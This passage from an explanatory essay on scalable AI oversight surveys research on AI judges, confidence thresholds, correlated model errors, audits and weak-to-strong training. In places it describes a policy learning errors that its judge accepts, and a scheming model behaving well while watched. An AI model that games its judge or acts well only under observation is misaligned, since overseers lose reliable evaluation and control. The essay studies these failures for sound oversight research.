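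An overseer can also check long-range forecasters on short-range questions. In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on earlier questions) predicted long-term risks to humanity, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given a 21.4 percent chance to the progress that occurred on a mathematics benchmark, and superforecasters had given it 9.3 percent. These results are a reason to trust neither group much on the timing of AI progress, but they don't show which group is right about the year 2100.

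If no outcome is available, forecasters can be scored against one another. Karger and colleagues asked 428 people to predict events about four weeks ahead and told them that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told another 423 that the prizes would go to those closest to the truth. The two groups were equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat a third group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse.

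The scheme depends on the group knowing that one member works hard. In Karger and colleagues' example, three people estimate how many will die in pandemics over the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, but they could also all say zero and win the same prize. If two of them know that the third always does the research, they have to do it too to match the third's answer.

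Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a similar idea to AI models. A weak model, called the expert, estimates how likely another model is to give a certain answer A_t, then sees answer A_s and estimates again. The model that gave A_s scores

log Pr(A_t | A_s) − log Pr(A_t)

A model scores well if its answer helps predict what other models will say, on the theory that honest and informative answers do this best. When models 5 to 20 times the judge's size tried to deceive it, ordinary grading did worse than random guessing. Scoring by prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the judge's size.

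Qiu and colleagues prove that each model then does best by being honest if all the others are honest too, as long as the models share the same prior beliefs or come from a large and varied pool. But being honest here means saying what one believes, and models trained on the same data may share a mistaken view of the next thirty years. They would still predict each other's answers very well.

### Checking forecasts against each other

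If a forecaster gives both main parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, we can tell before the election that the forecaster has made a mistake. Someone could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, that pay $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses the size of such guaranteed profits to measure how badly a model's forecasts contradict one another.

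They tested whether forecasts by models from 2024 followed ten rules of probability, then compared the results with the models' accuracy once the events had resolved. The most informative rule concerned conditional forecasts. For example, if a recession has a 40 percent chance, and high unemployment has a 50 percent chance given a recession, then the two together must have a 20 percent chance. The degree to which models broke this rule correlated with their Brier scores at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles, partly because better models do better on both measures. The rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

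A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes several of the checks, including that last one, but it fails the conditional rule because half of a half is a quarter. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers until they agreed. It became more consistent on the rules it used, but not reliably more accurate. A developer who rewards consistency may therefore get a model whose forecasts agree with one another but are wrong. The hostile adviser in the medical example passed a check of this kind because its false report was consistent with everything the designer knew.

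Consistency checks are better suited to rejecting forecasts than to accepting them. A serious contradiction is a good reason not to rely on a forecast for 2050, and an overseer can find one today without knowing anything about the subject. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will eventually give some idea of whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

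### When the outcome is the harm

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes partly because exposing people to real consequences raises ethical problems. In a shop, the worst consequence is that a customer has to return a television. But suppose an AI offers to control the safety valves of a chemical plant, and the overseer can't tell whether its design is sound. An explosion would prove that approving the design was wrong, but it can happen only if the overseer lets the AI take control, so the overseer can't wait for the outcome without first approving the design.

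A period without an explosion wouldn't help much either. If the design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an explosion on any given day, the plant would have to run without one for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, before that record became surprising at the usual 5 percent level. The overall safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss have a further difficulty, because a scheming model might behave well for as long as it expected to be watched.

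The researchers running the Swedish trial could watch for harm and stop if they found it, because any harm would have appeared gradually, as a few extra cancers per thousand women. An overseer can do the same where an AI's mistakes are small, frequent and reversible, by starting with a few cases and deciding in advance what result would end the trial. Where a single mistake would be irreversible, the overseer has to rely on tests and simulations done beforehand, and withhold approval if they aren't good enough.

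Withholding approval is safe only if nothing terrible happens in the meantime. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to choose policies while people were dying, and leaving things as they were was also a choice. Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many American deaths each of eleven policies, and two combinations of them, would prevent, and scored each team's estimates against the other's. They had no better way to score the estimates in time, because deaths could be counted only after the people the policies were meant to save had died.

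## Can an overseer tell which questions are beyond it?

An overseer that can't wait for the outcome has to decide whether its verdict is good enough to use. It can use its confidence as a guide, since most judges feel less sure about questions they can't answer well. This has worked in some experiments, but it doesn't catch the mistakes a judge makes confidently.

### Declining or deferring when unsure

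In selective prediction, a judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. Chow's rule for machines that read printed letters is an early version. Coverage is the share of questions the judge answers, and a stricter threshold normally lowers both coverage and the error rate. In learning to defer, a developer adds a second party, uses past cases to learn which of the two is more likely to be right on each kind of question, and assigns questions accordingly.

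In this invented example, a judge and a colleague both answer the same 100 questions.

| Judge's confidence | Questions | Judge right | Colleague right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 48 | 40 |
| Medium | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| Low | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 74 |

If the judge answers every question, 18 percent of its verdicts are wrong. If it declines the low-confidence questions, it answers 80 percent of the total and gets 10 percent of those wrong. If it answers only when highly confident, it answers half the questions and gets 4 percent of those wrong.

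Passing the 20 low-confidence questions to the colleague gives 85 right answers, more than the judge or the colleague gets alone. Giving the colleague the medium-confidence ones too lowers the total to 82, because the colleague is worse than the judge at those. To defer well, an overseer has to know which questions the colleague answers better, and it can't tell that from its own doubts alone.

### Checking facts with people and an AI

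Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth.

The AI rater was another Gemini model, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a rating. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its verdict was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that rating.

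The AI rater was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. Paid members of the public, who could also search the web, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote. (The paper's appendix gives the majority figure as 84.7 percent, still below the AI's.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using the people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent, a gain of about 30 sentences over the AI alone.

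The better-informed party, the AI, had to give up these questions. A judge that is weaker overall can still be better on particular questions, but using it for them requires a way to identify them in advance. The AI's confidence worked for this because the AI was more accurate when it was more confident. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 percent threshold on the same sentences they used to score the result, so the 89.3 percent is probably slightly too high, although other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

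They then tested nine ways of giving people the AI's help with the sentences it was unsure about. Showing them its search results and chosen quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 percent. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did better when the AI was right but clearly worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. People who saw only the quotations improved by 8 points where the AI was right and did no worse where it was wrong.

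When a larger group rated these sentences with the quotations visible, its majority was right 84.5 percent of the time, and the combined total reached 91.3 percent. Some of that rise may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

By the final round, people working without help were individually right on 82.7 percent of all sentences, up from 75.1 percent at the start, and the quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent, so a developer that had settled on that display early would by then have been making its raters less accurate.

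### A guarantee about future cases

Jain and colleagues' threshold had no guarantee for new sentences. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a guarantee for AI judges that compare two answers and predict which one most people would prefer. A cheap model judges first, and whenever a model isn't confident, the question goes to a stronger one. If the last model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict.

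Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using about 500 comparisons that people have already judged. They start with a very strict threshold, count how often the judge disagreed with the people when it was confident, and work out how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. They then loosen the threshold for as long as that upper bound stays within the user's limit.

The upper bound matters because a judge can look more accurate in a small sample than it is. If a judge makes 5 mistakes in 100 confident verdicts, its observed error rate is 5 percent. But a judge with a true error rate of about 10 percent would do that well one time in 20, so a cautious overseer should plan for 10 percent.

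On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78 percent of the time when it judged all of them. Jung and colleagues set a target of 85 percent agreement. Their system gave a verdict on 63 percent of the comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 trials with different random samples, compared with the guaranteed 90 percent. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was above 85 percent met the target in 0.1 percent of trials.

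The guarantee covers only agreement with the majority of people, so it does not protect against mistakes that most people make. It applies to the average over all accepted cases, so agreement could still be low on one kind of question. It also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the 500, as if the 500 had been drawn at random from all the cases together.

Jung and colleagues tested one departure from that last assumption by setting the thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to other chatbots' answers. The system still met its target in more than 90 percent of trials, though its coverage at the 85 percent target fell to 55 percent. The departure was mild, since nobody had trained those chatbots to satisfy this set of judges.

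*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extends the method to factual answers. Its judge searches the web when it is unsure, judges again with what it finds, and abstains if it is still unsure. The proof also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Strictly, it covers only thresholds fixed in advance, so a developer who tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the best needs a further correction, which Badshah and colleagues also report. According to *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), recent work found that similar guarantees for language models fail when the data change, unless someone verifies them again.

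### What training does to the guarantee

Training a policy against the judge changes the data in the way most likely to raise the error rate among the answers the judge accepts. Suppose that before training, a policy gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and the judge confidently accepts 560 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Then 2.6 percent of the 575 accepted answers are wrong, which is within a promised limit of 5 percent.

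The developer now rewards every answer that the judge confidently accepts. The policy gets no better at the task, but it learns to make a kind of error that the judge tends to miss, and the judge confidently accepts 180 of the 300 wrong answers. It now confidently accepts 740 answers in total, of which 24 percent are wrong. The acceptance ratio has fallen from 16 to 1.3, although the judge and its threshold have not changed. An overseer without ground truth sees only that the judge is confident more often, and may mistake this for progress.

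These numbers are invented, but training did raise the false-positive rate of the hurried readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A stricter threshold helps but doesn't restore the guarantee. Wrong answers that the judge half suspects no longer earn reward, but the policy can still earn it from wrong answers the judge doesn't doubt.

### Confidently wrong

Some of these mistakes exist before any training. A tenant who misunderstands a clause in a lease may feel as sure as one who understands it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the AI rater was wrong on about 236 sentences, and people saw only about 111 of them. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences on which the AI was confident, so people didn't check them.

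Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that current AI judges are also significantly more confident than their accuracy warrants. A developer can rescale a judge's confidence to match its record, for instance by reading "95 percent" as 80. But rescaling can't separate a right verdict from a wrong one if the judge was equally sure of both. The correction also may not carry over to a new subject, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats as a failure that can arise even if nobody has optimised the answers against the judge.

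Another remedy is to ask a second model, but it will often make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

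This matters for a judge that works out its own answer and accepts the AI's if the two match. Suppose the judge and the AI are each right on 80 percent of four-choice questions. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts 80 percent of right answers and about 7 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 12. Now suppose both are still right 80 percent of the time, but the judge is wrong on half of the questions the AI gets wrong, and when both are wrong, they choose the same answer 60 percent of the time. The judge then accepts 87.5 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of only 2.9.

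Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that all nine AI judges they tested gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. The judges marked free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same exam, with 51 percent against 41.

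In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they didn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. Neither their study nor Kim and colleagues' includes current models. If the trend has continued, though, models are becoming worse at checking one another while people are also finding it harder to check them.

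A panel of models has the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise that above 2.6. By a similar calculation, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) values a panel of ten at about 3.5.

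All nine of Kohli's model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. People also disagreed about many of these items, so some of the errors may be defensible. Still, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, so an overseer that acts only when all the models agree will act on a wrong verdict about one time in eleven.

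People may check a model better than another model would, because their mistakes are less like the first model's. In the fact-checking experiment, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences that were hard for the AI, so passing those sentences to people helped.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Confidence and agreement can both mislead, so an overseer needs some true labels. Experts are expensive, so one way to save money is to have an AI judge grade most answers and have experts label a few to correct the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how much this can save.

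The aim in their setting is to estimate how often a model is right. In its basic form, the correction takes the judge's average verdict over a large set of answers, then adjusts it by the average gap between judge and experts on a small set that both have graded. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, no unbiased method can save more than a share ρ² of the expert labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the notation of the decision rule,

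ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (m(1 − m))

where m is the share of all answers that the judge accepts.

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model answers correctly. A developer who needs 1,000 expert labels without the judge therefore needs at least 500 with it. Most judges save fewer labels than that. The judge with shared errors in the four-choice example has a ρ² of 0.29, so the developer would still need about 710 labels.

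A high rate of agreement doesn't help by itself. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time, and a judge accepts nine answers in ten at random. The judge agrees with the truth on 82 percent of answers and estimates the model's score correctly. But its acceptance ratio is 1 and its correlation with the truth is 0, so it saves no labels.

In tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving in labels was almost always below half, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they grade. It doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task, as it is for factorising numbers. The limit concerns a model's average score, so a judge that saves few labels may still be reliable on particular kinds of question.

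### Auditing one class of question at a time

To find which kinds of questions are beyond it, the overseer can group questions by features it can see beforehand, such as the subject or whether the judge has the source documents. In each group, experts label a random sample of the current policy's answers right or wrong without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample has to include answers the judge was confident about, since those are the ones the overseer would otherwise act on. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of model and judge against true labels, because a judge's errors depend on which model's answers it is grading.

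Suppose the experts label 200 answers about tenancy law and find 140 right and 60 wrong. The judge accepted 119 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, so s is 85 percent, f is 10 percent and the acceptance ratio is 8.5. But 6 in 60 is a small count, and f could be as high as 19 percent by the kind of upper bound that Jung and colleagues use. The ratio would then be about 4.5.

Under the decision rule, the ratio has to be above 2.1 if an error does five times as much harm as a success does good, and above 6.4 if it does fifteen times as much. The overseer can use the judge's verdicts in the first case, but in the second it should collect more labels or decline to adjudicate that class of questions.

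The audit gets harder as the model improves. If 190 of the 200 answers are right, there are only ten wrong ones to test the judge on. Even if the judge rejects all ten, f could still be as high as 26 percent. The overseer then needs to draw a larger sample, or to sample more heavily from answers likely to be wrong and weight the results to correct for this.

An overseer that only approves work can save labelling effort by labelling only accepted answers and estimating q, the share of them that are right. But q changes whenever the policy's success rate changes, even if the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that corrections which treat q as fixed can fail when the labelled sample has a different mix of right and wrong answers from later cases. Separate estimates of s and f remain valid when the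 mix changes, but not when the wrong answers become more or less convincing.

The experts' mistakes also distort the result. If they wrongly mark 7 of the 140 right answers as wrong, the judge will have accepted about 6 of those, and f will appear to be 18 percent instead of 10. If the same wrong answers fool both the experts and the judge, f will appear lower than it is, which is more dangerous.

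The overseer has to repeat the audit with new answers as the policy changes. An audit at the start of training is weak evidence of how reliable the judge will be at the end, because the policy can find new faults in the judge to exploit, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. A sudden rise between audits in the share of answers that the judge confidently accepts is a reason to label a fresh sample at once. If the developer retrains the judge on the labeled answers, the next audit needs new ones, because the judge may have improved only on the answers it was trained on.

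All of this requires experts whose labels are more reliable than the judge's verdicts. Such experts may not exist for some fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as estimating how likely a new model is to be scheming. Without them, the overseer can't measure the acceptance ratio, even if its judge is confident.

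## How can a model learn what its overseer declines to judge?

An audit might show that a judge can grade routine tenancy questions but not disputes about subletting. The developer still wants the model to handle subletting well, and the model will answer those questions whether or not anyone grades them. Its answers will depend on what it learned elsewhere, or on labels the developer knows are unreliable.

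### A bad grade or no grade

As a made-up example, suppose a model can answer a hard question in three ways. A plain answer is worth 0.5, and the judge grades it correctly. An intricate correct argument is worth 0.9 and an intricate flawed one is worth 0.1, but the judge can't follow either.

If the judge gives 0 to anything it can't follow, training removes both intricate arguments and the model settles on the plain answer. This removes the flawed argument but also limits the model to what its judge understands. If the judge leaves both arguments ungraded, training has no direct effect on either, and the model's choice between them depends on what it has learned from other questions. Training compares each grade with the average, so an ungraded output has the same effect as one with an exactly average grade.

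The reader who asked Christiano about giving low grades to anything the overseer can't understand thought this might only temporarily limit the agent to being no better than its overseer, since developers could later build a stronger overseer from it. Christiano answered that by the time an overseer can understand one sophisticated action, the agent will have found others that are even harder to understand. The reader then suggested that the overseer approve an action because it has visibly worked. Christiano replied that the agent may then again have information the overseer lacks, such as why the result only looks good.

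The reader also asked whether the overseer could approve an action if it would have gone ahead with that action after thinking of it itself. Christiano objected that people who work out a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works. An overseer that receives the same plan from a powerful search lacks that understanding, and the search may have picked the plan for a feature the overseer can't see.

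Leaving an answer ungraded avoids punishing good work, but it gives the model nothing to learn from. In the office-robot example from *Concrete Problems*, the owner could grade a few episodes chosen at random, so they were a fair sample of the rest. But declined questions differ from graded ones in whatever way led the overseer to decline them, so good behaviour on graded questions is weaker evidence of good behaviour on declined ones.

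### Training on labels that are often wrong

A developer could train a model on the judge's labels anyway and hope that it outperforms the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. They also trained the strong model on correct answers to set a performance ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the strong model trained only on the small model's labels outperforms the small model.

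They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

A student that equals its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. In one experiment, an old image classifier that was right 56.6 percent of the time supervised a stronger vision model. The student reached 64.2 percent, and the ceiling, set by the same model trained on correct labels, was 74.9 percent. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42 percent of the gap.

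When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it reaches when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, but some with stronger supervisors recovered more than 40 percent.

Results were worst on the task closest to an overseer's job, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. Burns and colleagues didn't train a chatbot against the resulting reward models, so the experiment also didn't test how much of that recovery would remain as a policy learned to exploit them.

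They did better on the language questions by letting the student disagree with its teacher. In place of the weak label alone, the training target became a mixture,

(1 − α) · weak label + α · student's own prediction

with α rising to as much as 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80. It helps if the student's confident disagreements are mostly correct, but it reinforces the student's own confident mistakes just as readily.

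These experiments used models from 2023 and earlier, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current models. The experiments still help show which of a teacher's errors a student copies.

### Errors that wash out and errors that spread

Suppose an overseer mislabels 20 of every 100 answers. If the errors are random, nothing about an answer indicates whether its label is wrong. A model that learns to recognise right answers will agree with 80 percent of the labels, and no other general rule will do better. With enough examples, the model can therefore learn the correct rule despite the overseer's errors.

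Now suppose the judge makes the same number of errors, but on exactly the 20 longest answers. A student that learns the truth still agrees with 80 percent of the labels, but one that learns the truth and reverses it for long answers agrees with all of them. Training therefore favours the second rule, and adding more labels with the same pattern of errors strengthens that preference.

Burns and colleagues compared the two cases on science questions, with labels of equal accuracy. When the errors were random, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels. When the student had all the information it needed to reproduce its supervisor's errors, it hardly improved on the supervisor. In an extreme case, they wrote the weak label into each question so that the student only had to copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Even with the mixed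 target, it fell from about 80 percent to less than 5 percent on average.

Ordinary students fell between these extremes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied some errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this may be falsely reassuring, because future models trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human judge would say.

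Weak labels are most useful where the judge's errors are careless slips. On questions that an overseer has reason to decline, the errors often follow a pattern that a capable student model can learn.

A developer can also have the strong model repair the labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model reads some questions with their weak labels, then writes new labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this method under the assumption that the model already contains several "concepts" and uses the weak labels to infer which one the teacher intends.

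Suppose that after reading the weak labels, a model still assigns a 10 percent probability to the concept "sounds correct" and the rest to "correct". About a tenth of its new labels will then follow the wrong concept, however many questions it relabels. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, both refinement and direct training on weak labels keep some error even with unlimited data. An idealised procedure that infers the concepts behind the weak labels would avoid that error, so the data contain enough information to do better. However, the procedure isn't practical for real language models.

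### Dropping some of the labels

One compromise is to keep only the labels the judge is confident about, as in selective prediction. Burns and colleagues trained the strong model on only the 5 to 20 percent of examples where the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were very bad, at around 60 percent accuracy, but not once they reached 70 to 80 percent. The supervisor's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so filtering probably stopped helping because the discarded labels still held useful information and their errors were scattered enough for the student to ignore.

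That result is evidence against a judge declining questions just because it is unsure. It applies less well to reinforcement learning. These students learned from a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces the answers and can learn which wrong ones the judge accepts.

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the student's confidence instead of the judge's. They train the student, a strong model, to estimate the probability that it knows the answer to a question. When the estimate is above 80 percent, they discard the weak label and train the model on its own answer. Otherwise, they keep the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

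In their main comparison, a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion. The table gives the share of the gap recovered.

| Test | All weak labels, plain training | Best rival method | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 45% | 60% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 18% | 40% | 41% |
| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 21% | 36% | 45% |

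The gaps were small, so the improvement over plain training was about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on each test. On BoolQ, the advantage over the best rival was negligible. With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, selective training recovered 65, 15 and 35 percent of the gap on the three tests. Without the part that estimates what the model knows, the main version still recovered 63 percent on the science questions and 31 percent on BoolQ, so that part accounts for only some of the gain on those two tests. It accounts for nearly all of the gain on CosmosQA.

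The method drops labels, but it differs from an overseer declining to judge. It tests whether the model knows the answer rather than whether the judge is likely to be wrong, and either can be true without the other.

| | Judge's label is reliable | Judge's label is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Model is predicted to know | Drops a good label, usually at little cost | Drops a bad label |
| Model is predicted not to know | Uses a good label | Uses a bad label |

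In the bottom right-hand case, an overseer should give no label, but Lang, Huang and Li still train the model on the judge's label. The top row depends on the model's estimate of its own knowledge. They train that estimate on other datasets and find that it carries over between subjects and levels of difficulty, but all those datasets have answer keys. If the model were confidently wrong about a question nobody can answer, it would be trained on its own misconception, and no one would see the error.

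### Training only on questions the judge can handle

A developer can instead train the model only on easier questions, where the judge's labels are good, and rely on it to apply what it learns to harder ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with competition mathematics problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. Using worked solutions and answers only from levels 1 to 3, they trained one model to solve problems and another, the evaluator, to grade solutions step by step. The evaluator then graded attempts at problems from levels 4 and 5, for which the researchers supplied only the questions.

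They expected grading to carry over to harder problems better than solving, and it did when the evaluator helped choose among finished attempts. In a similar test on programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 programs. This raised the share of interview-level problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved completely from 3.3 to 10.7 percent. On competition problems, the share rose from 0 to 3 percent.

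Using the evaluator as a training reward did less for hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0 percent of a mixed mathematics test, compared with 33.0 percent for an earlier model trained on all five levels. But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where its score rose from 44.1 to 53.8 percent. On hard problems it rose from 14.9 to 16.0 percent, or about three more problems out of roughly 260.

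Sun and colleagues also trained the model on easy questions alone using another algorithm, and it again scored 16.0 percent on the hard problems. When they added hard questions graded by the evaluator, the score fell to 10.7 percent, lower than before this stage of training began. In that case, the model would have done better if nobody had graded the hard questions. This result comes from one small model and one algorithm, and adding hard questions did not cause a similar drop with the first algorithm.

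Transfer also weakens as the test questions get harder relative to the training questions. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles, the models improved on somewhat harder ones, often up to a difficulty rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Every training label was correct, so label errors can't explain this.

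Easy questions also don't determine which rule the model learns. When the overseer can answer a question correctly, a model that has learned to say what is true gets the same grade as one that has learned to say what the overseer would believe. The two rules give different answers only on the hard questions, which nobody grades. More easy examples can't separate them, so the outcome depends on which rule the model learns more naturally.

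Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested for something close to this. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell right from wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. In some versions, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Other versions added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. These features were unrelated to correctness, but the most noticeable ones made the methods less accurate.

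### Training with no labels at all

If a model already has a good idea of what is true or helpful, a developer may be able to bring it out without any judge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for a set of labels that fit together. For a set D of labelled examples, they calculate

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both marked true. The constant α sets the balance between them. I(D) is necessary because the labels would be very easy to predict if they were all "true".

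The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It keeps the change if U rises. To avoid getting stuck, it also occasionally keeps a change that lowers U, but less often as the search goes on. The developer then trains the model on the finished labels.

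This method worked as well as training on correct labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking mathematics solutions. For judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from paid annotators. It also reached 80 percent accuracy at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, while five human annotators averaged 60 percent. An overseer should decline to judge questions like this last one, because the model can answer them much better than the people who would be grading.

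Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model built without human labels. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, scoring better on conversation and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from the reward model used for Claude 4 Opus, so they would not reflect any fault which that reward model fails to detect.

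The method can find only a concept the model already uses. To show this, Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. It predicted that person's choices no better than guessing. An overseer who declines to judge whether a plan fits a client's unusual wishes therefore can't use this method to learn those wishes. The model may still label plans coherently, but according to some other idea of a good plan.

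Coherence does not prove truth, as the example of the hostile medical adviser showed. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make label-free methods look too good, because truth is the most prominent pattern in them, right and wrong examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages. When public statements could be sorted by either accuracy or political leaning, most methods sorted them by leaning, even when prompted about accuracy.

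Their other datasets are closer to an overseer's real problem. In one, 99 or 100 percent of the computer commands were harmless, as they might be in a company's records, and the methods had to learn from these to rank malicious commands as more suspicious. Another mixed mathematics with political value judgments. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, so an overseer could see which of the method's answers to leave alone. No method was reliable on all these tests. Combining several label-free predictors, or mixing them with training on easy questions, helped only partly.

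The experiments used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. Stronger models may do better. The experiments also replaced the search for coherent labels with a method that was about as accurate and took less compute. But Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they had the correct labels, so the same failure would go unnoticed on a question that an overseer declined because it couldn't get correct labels.

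### What declining costs

The most obvious drawback of declining is that good work goes unused. If an overseer declines 20 questions and the AI would have been right on 14 of them, the overseer avoids 6 wrong answers but gives up 14 right ones. Declining is better than accepting all 20 only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

A model's behaviour on questions its overseer declines to grade can still change during training, because grades on other questions change the same parameters. For example, training on easy chess puzzles made some models slightly worse on the hardest ones. An overseer that never looks at the declined questions won't notice such changes. It also won't find out if its judge has become good enough to grade those questions.

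A few expert labels can reveal large changes, even if there are too few for training. If experts check 30 randomly chosen answers to declined questions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, by the same kind of upper bound as in the tenancy audit. This check would rule out a collapse in accuracy, but it could miss a rare, serious fault.

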